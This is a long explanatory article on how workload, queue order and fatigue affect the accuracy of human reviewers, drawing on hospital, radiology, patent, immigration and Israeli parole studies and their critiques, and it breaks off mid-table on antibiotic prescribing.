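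The immigration study adds evidence of a different effect. Immigration judges knew which verdict their employer preferred, whereas the patent office had not asked its examiners for more grants. The judges who had most often decided against their employer's preference changed the most. When an employer with a known preference sets a quota, a shift towards the preferred verdict may be a response to the employer rather than to time pressure.

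## What reviewers give up when the queue grows

Reviewers also speed up when nobody has set them a quota. They can see how much work is waiting and can shorten the wait by spending less time on each item. Most of the research on this comes from hospitals and service businesses, where staff decide when a job is finished.

### Work without a fixed end

Standard models of queues assume that each job needs a set amount of work. *Operations Systems with Discretionary Task Completion* (Hopp, Iravani and Yuen, 2007) studies jobs that end when the worker judges that enough has been done. An organisation can normally absorb a surge by using spare capacity or stock, or by making people wait. Hopp and colleagues point out that when workers have this discretion, quality is a fourth buffer, because it can fall to absorb the surge.

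Anand, Pac and Veeraraghavan (2011), in *Quality–Speed Conundrum*, modelled services that are worth more to customers when they take longer, but that also make other customers wait longer. A related model by Elmachtoub, Kanoria and Tan (2026), in *Joint Service Depth and Priority Design in Queueing Systems*, states the relation compactly. An item that gets *x* minutes on average yields a value *V*(*x*), which rises with *x* but by less for each extra minute. The reviewer can finish 1/*x* items a minute. If items are alike and arrive at random at a rate of λ per minute, and each minute until the verdict costs θ, the net value of an item is

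*V*(*x*) − θ*x* / (1 − λ*x*).

Here λ*x* is the load, and *x* / (1 − λ*x*) is the average time from arrival to verdict. The net value is highest when

*V*′(*x*) = θ / (1 − λ*x*)².

The reviewer should keep examining an item until the benefit of another minute no longer exceeds the harm from the delay it causes. That delay grows steeply with load. Adding one second to every item lengthens the average time to a verdict by 4 seconds at a load of 0.5 and by 100 seconds at 0.9.

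The table applies the formula to the earlier search model for hurried reviewers. It assumes that the reviewer has a 39% chance of finding a given fault in the first minute, and that finding every fault would be worth 200 minutes of delay per item.

| Items arriving per hour | Best time per item | Load | Average time to verdict | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.3 minutes | 0.52 | 13 minutes | 96% |
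| 10 | 4.3 | 0.71 | 15 | 88% |
| 20 | 2.4 | 0.82 | 13 | 71% |
| 30 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 11 | 57% |

Six times as many items arrive in the last row as in the first, but people wait no longer for a verdict. Only the quality of review suffers, with the share of missed faults rising from 4% to 43%. A manager who tracked only waiting times would not notice the problem.

Hopp and colleagues also found that adding capacity can make congestion worse. With the same numbers, if a second reviewer takes half of the 30 items an hour, the best time per item rises from 1.7 minutes to 3.1. The average time to a verdict then rises from 11 minutes to 14, and the share of faults found from 57% to 79%. Anand and colleagues similarly found that competing businesses serve customers more slowly when they have more competitors. An organisation that hires reviewers may therefore gain accuracy even if its queue gets no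 shorter.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) models how to weigh one more diagnostic test against the delay to everyone else. People may not follow such models, and *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Kremer and de Véricourt, 2023) tests one in the laboratory. In that model, it can be efficient to give a verdict on little or no information, or to stop while a test result is still pending. The paper examines biases including undertesting, which means gathering less information than is efficient, and a tendency to finish a task once it has begun.

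Hasty decisions can also create more work. Suppose each review takes four minutes and 5% of reviews, including repeats, have to be redone. Each item then takes about 4.2 minutes on average. If the reviewer cuts the time to 3.5 minutes and 20% have to be redone, the average rises to about 4.4 minutes and the queue grows faster. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) argues for this reason that organisations should judge AI tools by their effect on congestion, rework and human oversight under load, as well as on average task speed.

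### Hospital transporters and heart patients

Evidence that real workers speed up comes from a US teaching hospital. In *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, Kc and Terwiesch (2009) studied two very different jobs there, moving patients around the building and caring for them after heart and chest surgery. They measured how busy the staff were by the share of transporters on a job or the share of beds in use. "Occupancy" is a better name for this share than "load" because, unlike load as defined here, it cannot exceed 1.

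Transporters made about 17,000 trips that lasted 12.6 minutes on average. When occupancy was 20% higher, they finished a trip about 3% faster, after adjustment for route, equipment, time of day and individual transporter. The comparison excludes the wait for a transporter to arrive. The hospital tracked each person's performance electronically, so transporters had a reason to hurry when requests piled up.

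The transporters then slowed down as they tired. Kc and Terwiesch measured overwork as how far recent occupancy had exceeded its usual level. After four hours at 10 percentage points above that level, trips took about 0.9% longer. Being 10 points busier at the time of a trip made it about 2% quicker, so fatigue undid a little less than half of the gain. The estimate of fatigue is only just distinguishable from zero.

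In the surgical unit, fatigue mattered more. The 2,740 patients stayed 13 days on average, and the unit was 78% full. A 10% rise in occupancy shortened stays by 18%, or more than two days. But if the unit had also been 10% busier throughout the week before a patient arrived, the stay was about 19% longer, which cancels the reduction. Kc and Terwiesch suggest that tired doctors take longer to decide on a discharge, or make mistakes that lead to complications. When their model left out the preceding week, the same rise in occupancy shortened stays by only about 5%, or 0.7 days. This figure is probably more realistic for a typical busy day, since busy days tend to follow one another.

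#### Early discharge as a false approval

A discharge is also a review decision, because a doctor has to judge whether the patient is well enough to leave. Sending someone home too early is a false approval, and doctors are more tempted to do it when the ward is full. Kc and Terwiesch found that each day of early discharge raised the odds of dying within the next 30 days by 14%. Fewer than 1% of discharged patients died within those 30 days, so each day added a risk of less than 1.4 in 1,000. The hospital seems to have shortened stays mostly for patients who could safely leave.

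Overwork had a larger effect on patients still in the unit, of whom 6.8% died. The risk was 2.2 percentage points higher when occupancy over the previous week had been 10 points above its usual level. A rise from 6.8% to 9.0% is an increase of about a third, though the paper's abstract describes it as a 2% increase in the likelihood of death. With fewer than 200 deaths in the sample, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 4 percentage points.

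Current occupancy had no reliable effect on deaths, before or after discharge. Together, the results suggest that a short surge did little harm but a long one was harmful. The hospital did not record when a transporter took a patient to the wrong place or skipped a protocol, so it is unknown whether faster transport led to mistakes.

### A tipping point on German wards

A larger study did find that crowding itself was dangerous, but only when wards were nearly full. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013), in *Stress on the Ward*, followed 82,280 patients in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals for their first week in hospital. Each had one of six conditions with a high risk of death, such as stroke, heart attack or pneumonia.

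Kuntz and colleagues expected hospitals to cope with rising occupancy up to a point. Hospitals normally keep 10 to 15% of beds free. When those fill, managers pay for overtime, hire temporary nurses and cancel planned operations, while doctors and nurses work harder and give priority to the sickest patients. Staff have to cut corners with seriously ill patients only after these measures run out. Stress may then also impair the staff's memory and attention.

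To look for such a point, the researchers let the effect of occupancy *X* on the risk of death change slope at an unknown level τ:

effect = β₁*X* + β₂ max(*X* − τ, 0).

Of the occupancy thresholds tested, 92.5% fitted the deaths best, though the true value could plausibly lie between 89 and 96%. Below the threshold, occupancy had no measurable effect on deaths. Above it, each percentage point added about 34 deaths for every 100,000 days that patients spent in hospital, compared with an average of 757.

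In the model, 78 of the 4,247 deaths, or one in 55, were attributable to occupancy above the tipping point. All 78 were among the 17% of patients who experienced such crowding, and they made up one in seven deaths in that group. An average over all patients would therefore have hidden most of the danger to those on the fullest wards.

The result passed several checks. Kuntz and colleagues allowed for up to nine changes of slope, and a single one near the top of the range still fitted best. Early discharge could distort the results of a simpler study. If doctors send healthier patients home when beds run short, those who remain are sicker, and the death rate rises even if care is no worse. The researchers therefore counted discharged patients as having survived the week. A second method, which modelled the decision to discharge, put the tipping point at 92.4%.

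The claim that occupancy was harmless below the tipping point is less certain, because the risk also rose slightly there when the researchers followed patients for two weeks instead of one. They prefer the one-week result because patients who stay longer are increasingly a mix of the nearly recovered and the very sick.

The 92.5% figure also cannot serve as a limit for other queues. The researchers did not know how many beds were in use, so they divided the number of patients each night by the highest number the department had on any night. Although the deaths fit the account of exhausted buffers, discharge records do not show what overworked staff did differently.

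### Flat, curved and threshold effects

Accuracy can respond to a growing workload in several ways, and a study that assumes a straight line may miss the effect.

| Shape | As workload rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | quality stays the same | current occupancy and deaths in the US surgical unit |
| Inverted U | performance improves, then declines | waiters |
| Threshold | quality holds, then falls | occupancy and deaths on German wards |

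Tan and Netessine, whom Kuntz and colleagues cite, studied restaurant waiters and found a curved relation between workload and performance. Their results implied that a restaurant could raise its revenue by employing fewer staff. More work can therefore improve performance, at least for people who have too little to do. But revenue doesn't measure accuracy. A waiter who sells more in a busy hour may also bring more wrong orders, just as a reviewer who clears more items may approve more faults.

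A study that finds no effect may simply have been too small. Kuntz and colleagues calculated that if crowding affects 15% of patients and raises their risk of death from 5% to 5.5%, a study needs more than 85,000 patients to detect the difference reliably. The US surgical unit had 2,740. It was also rarely full enough to test for a threshold near 92.5% occupancy, 1.7 standard deviations above its average.

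If errors rise only above a threshold, a reviewer's average workload is a poor predictor of their errors. Suppose two teams average 85% of capacity, one steadily and the other swinging between 70 and 100%. If the threshold is just above 85%, only the second team would make extra errors. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that sharing beds among nearby hospitals would have prevented about a third of the deaths due to crowding, without adding capacity. The radiology records described earlier show that errors per scan rose with shift volume, but not whether the rise was gradual or sudden.

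### Why surges are hard to study

A surge often changes the mix of items as well as the number. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of faulty items. On a normal day 100 items arrive, five of them faulty, and the reviewer approves one of the five. On a busy day 50 more arrive, ten of them faulty. The reviewer works just as carefully but approves three of the 15 faulty items, so false approvals rise from 1% to 2% of all items reviewed. If the extra items were faulty less often than usual, the rate would fall, which could hide a decline in care.

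Kc and Terwiesch suggested that others test whether workload affects loan underwriting and airport baggage screening. At a bank, applications may surge when interest rates fall, and the people who apply then may be safer borrowers than usual, so few of their loans would default even if loan officers had stopped checking incomes. Default rates, like most later outcomes, would also leave out applicants who were wrongly rejected.

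Securities regulators, who read companies' financial reports for errors and omissions, face a predictable surge. Most large US companies end their financial year in December, so their annual reports arrive together in late winter. Comparing reviews from March with reviews from August would mix the effect of workload with differences between the companies. Review quality is also hard to measure by counting the corrections that a regulator's questions prompt, because a low count may reflect either a hasty review or accurate accounts.

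Both problems become smaller if similar items reach reviewers with different amounts of waiting work. A bank could assign applications in rotation, then compare officers covering for an absent colleague with others working the same week. A regulator could compare similar companies whose reports arrived at the same time but went to teams with queues of different lengths. In either case, the researchers would need to audit the decisions blind, as in a test of a cap on radiologists' shifts, and check that busy reviewers had not passed their harder cases to someone else.

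### The steps that reviewers drop first

No study here directly observed which steps reviewers omit as a queue grows, but several offer clues. Steps that protect against an unlikely problem are easy to drop because skipping them usually has no visible result. The surgical unit first cut the time patients spent in hospital after an operation, which matters only if complications develop. Patent examiners with fewer hours seem to have searched less, and the signed decision looks the same whether or not the search was complete.

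Paperwork also suffers under a heavy workload. In *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement* (2012), Powell, Savin and Savva studied the trauma department of a large city hospital, where doctors had to document how ill each patient was. Overworked doctors recorded fewer patients as severe cases, so the hospital earned less per patient. This is closer to desk review than most hospital evidence, because the doctors were choosing a category and supporting it from a file. An ordinary quality report would not reveal missing diagnoses, since a severely ill patient whose doctor left one out looks the same on paper as a healthier patient.

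Missing paperwork can distort research on workload too. Kuntz and colleagues used the other illnesses in each patient's discharge record to adjust for the risk of death. If busy German doctors left some of these out, patients on crowded wards would look healthier than they were. The model would then predict too few deaths among them, and the estimated effect of crowding on deaths would be too high.

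Organisations can also make the trade openly, by setting a rule for which items a person sees as the backlog grows. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a service in which an algorithm handles most cases and people can override it. The level of risk at which a person steps in depends on how many cases are waiting and how reliable the algorithm currently is. A written rule of this kind at least leaves a record of which items nobody examined, whereas when individual reviewers make the same choice, the record shows a verdict and a reviewer's name even for the items they didn't examine.

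To detect dropped steps, an auditor would need, besides the verdict, records of how the reviewer worked, such as how long each file was open, which documents they opened and how many searches they ran. Comparing these records between busy and quiet days could show a change long before appeals or later outcomes did. The records have limits, since a file can stay open while the reviewer works on something else, and an experienced reviewer may skip a document because it is irrelevant.

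## Choosing the easy items first

A longer queue also gives reviewers more items to choose from. A reviewer who takes the short, simple ones finishes more in a day, so counting finished items rewards that choice. Reviewers with a personal queue leave the hard items for later, while in a shared queue those items tend to fall to a colleague who doesn't pick and choose. Radiologists call this cherry-picking. Health Imaging's *How to prevent cherry picking on radiology worklists* attributes it partly to human nature and partly to pay that rewards reading more scans, regardless of complexity.

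### Ten items, two of them long

Taking short items first has the advantage of shortening the average wait. Suppose ten items are waiting for one reviewer. Eight take 5 minutes each and two take 40 minutes each, so the whole queue takes 120 minutes. The table shows how long items wait for a verdict.

| Order | Average wait | Longest wait, short items | Longest wait, long items |
|---|---|---|---|
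| Shortest first | 38 minutes | 40 minutes | 120 minutes |
| First come, long items third and seventh | 69.5 | 120 | 105 |
| First come, long items at the front | 94 | 120 | 80 |

In a queue of eight 5-minute items and two 40-minute items, the last verdict comes after 120 minutes whatever the order, but the order changes the average wait. Starting with a long item delays eight short ones by 40 minutes each, whereas doing all the short items first delays only the two long ones by that much. *What's in a Queue?* (Kagan, 2026) cites a 1966 result that taking the shortest items first minimises the average wait.

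The long items do much worse if new 5-minute items keep arriving and the reviewer always takes a short one when there is one.

| New short items | First long item finished | Second long item finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | after 80 minutes | after 120 minutes |
| One every 10 minutes | 115 | 195 |
| One every 6 minutes | 255 | 495 |
| One every 5 minutes | never | never |

In the last row, the reviewer decides every short item within 40 minutes but never finishes the two long ones. A manager who averaged the waits of finished items would see nothing wrong, because the average leaves out the two long items. In first-come order, the reviewer would finish both within two hours, no matter how many new items arrived. The patent office's oldest-case rule limits this kind of delay.

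### Radiologists who leave the assigned order

The example assumes that choosing takes no time. Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, tested this with 2.4 million radiological diagnoses. Each radiologist had a personal queue and could read cases out of order. They tended to jump to cases they expected to finish quickly and to cases similar to the one they had just read. They did this more as they gained experience and when the queue was longer or more varied.

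Radiologists may leave the queue order when the next case looks unusually hard, so simply comparing cases read in and out of turn could mislead. The researchers instead relied on cases reaching the queues at random, which made it a matter of chance whether a shorter or more similar case was waiting further back. Having such a case in the queue affects how tempting it is to leave the order, but should not otherwise affect how long the chosen case takes.

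Estimates in Ibanez and colleagues' online appendix imply the following differences between cases of the same type, such as two chest X-rays.

| What the radiologist read | Reading time, compared with taking the next case in line |
|---|---|
| A case from further back | 9% longer |
| The shortest case, from further back | 15% longer |
| A similar case, from further back | 6% longer |
| The next case in line, which happened to be similar | 1% shorter |

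Leaving the queue's order probably slowed radiologists because they spent time looking through the queue. Reading similar cases in a row saved a little time when they came up by chance, but searching for them took more time than it saved. The slowdown was smaller for experienced radiologists. How often a radiologist had left the order in the past did not affect their current speed, which also suggests that the delay comes from each search. However, cases that followed the shortest case in the queue took about 3% longer, an effect that mostly faded over the next two cases.

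Pearson reports in *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time* that the researchers estimated keeping to the worklist order would have saved the practice 2,494 hours a year and raised its profits by 3%. Those hours equal the work of about 1.4 full-time radiologists, assuming each works 1,800 hours a year. The study measured speed, so it does not show whether radiologists missed more findings in the cases they chose.

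### Emergency doctors and easier patients

When doctors share a queue, taking an easy patient can leave a harder one to a colleague. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 90,000 visits to one US emergency department over two years. It counted as easy the 18% of patients whose conditions nurses had rated less serious. For each extra patient a doctor was already treating, the odds that the next one they picked would be easy rose by 18%, which would raise an 18% chance to about 21%.

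Doctors with an average number of patients took a little over half as long with an easy patient as with a harder one. The paper treats this as a short-term gain in productivity. But someone still has to treat the harder patients, so part of the gain comes from counting the easy work first.

To look for a long-term drawback, KC and colleagues split the doctors in half by how strongly they shifted toward easy patients when busy. The half that shifted more took 5.6% longer per patient, after adjustment for severity and other characteristics. They also generated about 6% fewer relative value units (RVUs) per patient. RVUs measure the work in each medical service, and US insurers use them to set doctors' pay. The researchers suggest that doctors who avoid hard cases miss chances to learn from them.

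This comparison does not follow doctors over time, so it cannot show whether they slow down. Doctors who were already slow may turn to easy patients to cope. The journal version, *Task Selection and Workload* (2020), dropped "long-term" from its subtitle. The severity rating also has only two levels, so some doctors may have picked the easiest patients within each. That could explain their lower RVUs but not their longer times, because easier patients should have made them look faster.

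The paper also describes a laboratory experiment in which people with more to do were more likely to choose an easy task. Francesca Gino, one of the authors, was responsible for that experiment. Her three co-authors state on Many Co-Authors, a website about who collected the data in her joint papers, that they never had the experiment's raw data and that she was not involved in collecting the hospital data. The hospital data are therefore the better evidence.

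### Pay per scan

Many radiologists who work from home earn a set amount for each scan, however long it takes. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Cherry picking easy radiology reads part 1*, a columnist complains that a normal CT scan read in three minutes pays the same as a complicated one that takes half an hour. At those rates, a radiologist who read only normal scans would earn ten times as much per hour as one who read only complicated ones.

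Lagzi, Quiroga and colleagues (2023), in *Negative externality on service level across priority classes*, studied a platform where remote radiologists choose scans from a shared pool. The data cover 2.1 million scans from 62 hospitals, read by 115 radiologists between 2014 and 2017. According to Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads*, results came back much faster for low-priority scans that paid well for the work involved. Reading took up only a small part of the total time, so the difference came mainly from how soon someone picked up the scan. Higher-priority scans also had longer delays when there were more of these well-paid scans.

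Pay probably affected which scans radiologists chose, because well-paid scans moved faster than other low-priority ones. A pool with many well-paid scans may also be a busy one, which would delay everything but would not explain that difference.

The researchers found no sign that radiologists neglected medically urgent scans. West Virginia University's *As patients wait for imaging results, WVU research links delays* (2023) reports that late results were most common for "expedited" scans, which have little medical urgency but may be needed before a patient can leave hospital. Quiroga suggests that the platform hide well-paid routine scans when expedited ones are about to miss their deadlines. He says this would cost almost nothing and radiologists would not notice it, though some might lose income without knowing why.

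### Do easy picks lead to more errors?

Kagan measured accuracy as well as speed in online experiments where people filled grocery orders of one, three or ten items. Each order paid 5 cents, regardless of its size. In the first experiment, 100 people could fill the orders in any sequence but had to finish them all. In the 30 seconds after a new order arrived, they passed over an older, larger order about 28% of the time. After a minute without arrivals, they did so 11% of the time.

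Medium-sized orders that people took out of turn contained errors 17.2% of the time, compared with 9.0% for other medium-sized orders. But when Kagan compared each person's picks with the same person's other orders, the difference shrank and was no longer distinguishable from zero. This suggests that careless people pick easy orders more often, rather than picking itself causing the errors. The within-person comparison is weak by itself because it rests on 54 people. The odds of an error on a picked order could plausibly have been from less than half to more than three times the odds on the same person's other orders.

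A later experiment gives better evidence because it imposed the order on some participants. People who had to take the easiest orders first made about 30% fewer errors than those who chose freely or those who had to take the oldest first. Most of the improvement was among weaker workers, who may have benefited from starting with simple orders. A fixed order did not change the average speed, but it slowed the most able workers.

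Doing the easy items first therefore did not reduce accuracy in this task and probably improved it. The results may not carry over to professional review. The screen showed the size of every order, so choosing took almost no time, whereas a radiologist may have to open a case to see how hard it is. Participants also could not leave the large orders to someone else.

### Matching and grouping items

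Reviewers may also choose well because they know which items suit their expertise. *Subspecialized radiological reporting reduces radiology report turnaround time* (Zabel, Leschka and colleagues, 2020) compared reporting times at eleven sites before and after radiologists began to specialise in particular parts of the body. Reports were ready sooner after the change, but the organisation centralised its reporting at the same time, so specialisation may not explain the whole gain.

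An organisation can get these benefits without having reviewers search the queue. Software can send items to the right specialist and group similar ones, although the radiologists in the study by Ibanez and colleagues gained only about 1% when similar cases happened to follow one another. The *Workflow Best Practices Guide* from Intelerad, which sells radiology software, warns that assigning every scan to a particular radiologist will slow results down. This could happen if scans wait behind one radiologist's hard case while a colleague is idle.

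Reports came faster at one US cancer centre after software began assigning scans to radiologists, who had previously picked their own. Law, Terzic and colleagues (2024) analysed 232,022 CT scans from the centre in *Integrated Automatic Examination Assignment Reduces Radiologist Interruptions*. The software gave priority to patients with an upcoming appointment, then to the oldest scans. The average time to a report fell from 337 minutes to 251 for patients with an appointment the same day, and from 914 to 474 for the rest. Staff also made 60% fewer urgent requests for a reading. The number of scans per radiologist hardly changed, but the first wave of COVID-19 fell between the two periods compared, and other working habits may also have changed.

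### Comparing reviewers who choose their own items

Choice makes it hard to tell how good a reviewer is. Suppose two equally fast people share the ten-item queue. In 40 minutes, one finishes all eight short items and the other finishes one long item. By count, the first looks eight times as productive. Error rates can mislead in the same way, as in this invented example:

| Reviewer | Errors on short items | Errors on long items | Errors on all items |
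|---|---|---|---|
| A, with 90 short and 10 long | 3% | 12% | 3.9% |
| B, with 50 short and 50 long | 2% | 10% | 6.0% |

Reviewer B is more accurate on both kinds of item but has the higher overall error rate. In this example, comparing the reviewers on short and long items separately would solve the problem, but in practice items of the same kind also differ. *The Composite Severity Score for Lumbar Spine MRI* shows that disease severity predicts how long a radiologist spends on a lower-back scan. A radiologist who picked out the healthy backs would therefore look fast even in a comparison limited to lower-back scans.

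The timing of decisions can also distort comparisons, for example when patent examiners leave close cases until the deadline. A reviewer's record for one month doesn't include the hard items they are still putting off.

People may also choose the conditions they work under. Cadena and Smith (2021), in *Performance Pay, Productivity, and Strategic Opt-Out*, studied a health centre that began offering staff pay per patient visit. Staff on the new plan handled 18% more visits, but only a small part of the increase came from individuals responding to the incentive. The rest came from changes in who worked there and when people chose to join the plan.

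Random assignment removes most of this bias, because every reviewer gets the same mix of items on average. Small samples can still be uneven. If a fifth of items are long, a reviewer who receives 100 at random will usually get between 12 and 28 long ones.

Texas Children's Hospital began using software to assign non-urgent CT and MRI scans to its neuroradiologists instead of letting them choose. The standard deviation of their hourly output then fell by 26%, according to McKee (2021) in *Automated Assignment Tool May Make Radiologists’ Workloads More Equitable*. This suggests that the earlier differences in output were partly due to which scans each radiologist read. Output also rose for the four least productive radiologists and fell for the four most productive, but that is weaker evidence because extreme results tend to move back towards the average by chance. The average time to a result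 for urgent scans, which radiologists could still choose, fell from 83 minutes to 59.

An oldest-first rule has a similar effect in a shared queue, since each reviewer has to take whatever comes next. Reviewers can still get around it by waiting until an easy item reaches the front. In a personal queue, the rule cannot correct an unfair mix of items, but it stops reviewers from keeping hard items out of the record by putting them off indefinitely.

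Kagan cites research by Bray and colleagues (2016) on judges who had to finish their oldest case before opening a new one. Their cases took less time on average, and the appeal rate fell. The rule also stopped the judges from working on many cases at once, so case order may explain only part of the improvement.

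## Decision fatigue and the Israeli parole study

Reviewers who take items strictly in order may still judge the last item in a session differently from the first. *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) defines decision fatigue as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less mental effort, as people work longer or make more decisions without a break. If the effect is real, reviewers make this shift even when they have enough time for each item.

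Three other conditions can have the same effect, and they often occur together.

| Condition | Builds up with | What should relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision fatigue | decisions since the last break | rest |
| Sleepiness | hours awake, and time of night | sleep |
| Hunger | hours since the last meal | food |
| Shortage of time | work still to do before a deadline | fewer items or a longer session |

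Sleepiness is the most likely reason the radiology fellows made more errors at night. A midday meal break relieves fatigue and hunger and ends the rush to finish before the meal. The best-known study of decision fatigue compares decisions before and after meals, so it cannot separate these causes.

### The parole boards

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on 50 days. The judges led two parole boards that handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Of the rulings, 78% were on parole and the rest were on other requests, such as removing a tracking device. A judge decided about 23 cases a day, at six minutes each. A late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions.

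Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session. The rate fell to almost zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a break. The fall remained after adjusting for crime severity, months served, previous imprisonments and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to join. All eight judges granted more requests at the start of a session than at the end.

Refusals took less work, averaging 5.2 minutes and 47 written words, compared with 7.4 minutes and 90 words for grants. Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges defaulted to refusal as repeated decisions tired them. When their model included both the number of cases and the minutes since the break, only the number of cases mattered. This suggests that making decisions, more than the passage of time, caused the shift toward refusal, but the two rise together and their effects are hard to separate. The researchers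 did not measure the judges' tiredness or mood.

The parole study also counted postponements as refusals. Nearly half the refusals, or 31% of all rulings, postponed the case, by about a month on average. A judge may postpone a case for reasons unrelated to fatigue, such as a missing document.

### Who came last

The result depends on strong and weak cases being equally likely to come early. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were, because the order depended mainly on when lawyers arrived. The lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings, and judges called breaks without knowing the details of the next case. Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions at Cornell Law School, said in Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011) that the finding was too neat to be plausible. He suspected that the judges had arranged the order of the cases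 without the researchers realising.

In 2011, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard examined the study's original data and another 227 decisions, and interviewed a parole judge, three lawyers and five officials. Collins (2017), in *The “effect is too large” heuristic*, quotes their conclusion that the order of cases was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Within a session, prisoners without a lawyer usually went last, and they were less likely to get parole.

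Suppose judges grant 50% of requests from prisoners with lawyers and 20% from those without. If everyone with a lawyer goes first, the rate falls from 50% to 20% during the session even though the judges' standards stay the same. For the order of cases alone to bring the rate almost to zero, prisoners without lawyers would have to lose nearly every time.

Danziger and colleagues replied that the fall in favorable rulings remained after they adjusted for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that they did not report whether the fall was still as large.

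### Breaks that come before long cases

Glöckner also showed that a judge who never tires could produce much of the curve. He simulated 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserved a grant. Grants and refusals each took as long on average as they did in the real hearings. Sessions lasted up to an hour, and if the next case would run past the hour, the judge took a break and heard it afterwards.

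Cases that end in a grant take longer, so fewer of them fit into the last minutes of a session. With five minutes left, only 12% of grants would fit, compared with 46% of refusals. The share of grants among the cases that the judge could still hear would be

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 0.13,

or 13% instead of 36%. The long cases that did not fit go first in the next session and raise the rate there. In the simulation, the rate fell from about 45% to almost zero.

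The simulated judge only needs to know roughly how long a case will take, not how it will end, and a thick file or the presence of a lawyer might be enough to tell. When Glöckner removed this foresight, the fall disappeared, but a fall of about 15 points came back once he copied two features of the original study: similar rulings tended to follow each other, and the researchers had left the last 5% of cases in each session out of their graph. Leaving out those cases removed grants, because a case that ran past the time limit was more likely to be a grant.

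Glöckner estimates that these mechanisms could explain a fall of 15 to 45 points. The upper figure depends on the assumption that judges could guess the length of the next case, which is doubtful because a clerk gave them the details only when the prisoner appeared. The simulation also does not explain why judges began at 65%, especially first thing in the morning, when they were unlikely to have a case left over from the day before.

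### What judges did after a grant

Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, obtained the original data and found the same fall. They then tested another prediction of the theory. If granting a request takes more mental effort than refusing it, a judge who has just granted one should be less likely to grant the next.

They found the opposite. In their main model, each case already heard in the session multiplied the odds of a grant by 0.66, and each earlier grant multiplied them by 1.43. The odds therefore fell by about a third after a refusal but by only 6% after a grant, when both multipliers applied. Runs of similar cases could explain this. If a board heard one prison's cases together and some prisons sent stronger cases than others, an early grant would predict later ones however tired the judge was.

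Differences between judges could also produce this result, so Daljord and colleagues estimated a separate pattern for each. Only one of the eight judges fitted all the theory's predictions, and two clearly contradicted it. The evidence on the other five was inconclusive, with an average of only 139 rulings per judge. Fatigue could still affect rulings in other ways. For example, tired judges may rely more on first impressions, which could make them either stricter or more lenient.

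### New data from the same boards

Two of the original researchers later collected more rulings from the same boards. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 decisions on new parole requests from 2005, 2006 and 2008, excluding postponements. The grant rate fell from about 60% to 30% within a session. After adjustment for differences between cases, it fell by 1.4 percentage points with each later place in the order.

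Prisoners whose cases were heard later were again less likely to have a lawyer, but this explains little of the fall in parole rates. The share with a lawyer was 17 percentage points higher among the first three cases than among later ones, and having a lawyer raised the chance of parole by 18 points. The difference in representation would therefore lower the parole rate for later cases by only about 3 points (0.17 × 18). Eleven other characteristics, including behaviour in prison, did not differ reliably between early and late cases.

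The new data also give little support to Glöckner's explanation. If judges had saved long cases for after the break, the first cases in a session should have taken longer than the last, but they did not. The fall was about as steep when the researchers left out the last five minutes of each session.

Meier and colleagues also found that a prisoner's chance of returning to prison by 2013 rose by about 0.9 percentage points with each later place in the order, which makes the order look less random. They conclude that refusing parole makes people more likely to reoffend. For this to explain the whole pattern, releasing a borderline prisoner about six months early would have to cut the chance of a return to prison by 64 percentage points. At least 64% of borderline prisoners would then have to return if refused, compared with 42% of all prisoners in the study. The estimate is imprecise, and the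 true effect could plausibly be as small as 13 points. But the prisoners who came later may have been more likely to reoffend for reasons missing from the researchers' data, in which case the judges were right to refuse more of them.

The grant rate therefore still fell within sessions in both sets of data. The adjusted estimate of 1.4 percentage points per case, or about 14 points over ten cases, is a better guide to the size of the fall than the drop from 65% to zero. Fatigue is one possible cause. Nobody has established which rulings were wrong, so the judges may have refused too many late requests, granted too many early ones, or done neither.

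### Ego depletion

The theory behind the parole study, known as ego depletion, came from laboratory psychology. It holds that self-control and decision-making draw on a limited mental resource, which rest or food can restore. In a typical experiment, some participants do a demanding task and others an easy one, then everyone does a second task that requires self-control. If the theory is right, those who did the demanding task should do worse on the second.

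Glöckner cites a replication in which 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people. The demanding task worsened performance by 0.04 standard deviations, not distinguishable from zero. A review that corrected for journals' preference for positive results put the effect between −0.10 and 0.25. By comparison, a fall in the grant rate from 65% to 5% corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations. An effect of 0.25 would lower the rate from 65% to about 54%, and an effect of 0.04 to about 63%.

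The psychologist Daniel Lakens, whom Collins quotes, argued that people should dismiss the parole finding because no psychological mechanism could have such a large effect. His argument is a good reason to doubt the size of the original estimate, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. A morning of parole hearings may also tire people more than a short laboratory task. The failed replication is therefore stronger evidence against the proposed mechanism than against the idea that people become less careful after working for a long time.

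### Antibiotics, screening and loans

Doctors' prescriptions offer a test with many more decisions. Jeffrey Linder and colleagues (2014) studied antibiotic prescribing for acute respiratory infections in 21,867 visits to 204 clinicians, comparing the first, second, third and fourth hours of a clinic session, according to The Hospitalist's *Ego depletion in the clinic*. Clinicians prescribed more antibiotics as the session went on. Patient Care Online gives the rates from a related report by Linder's team:

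| Diagnosis | Last hour of the session | Earlier hours |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics may be appropriate | 78.8% | 76.4% |
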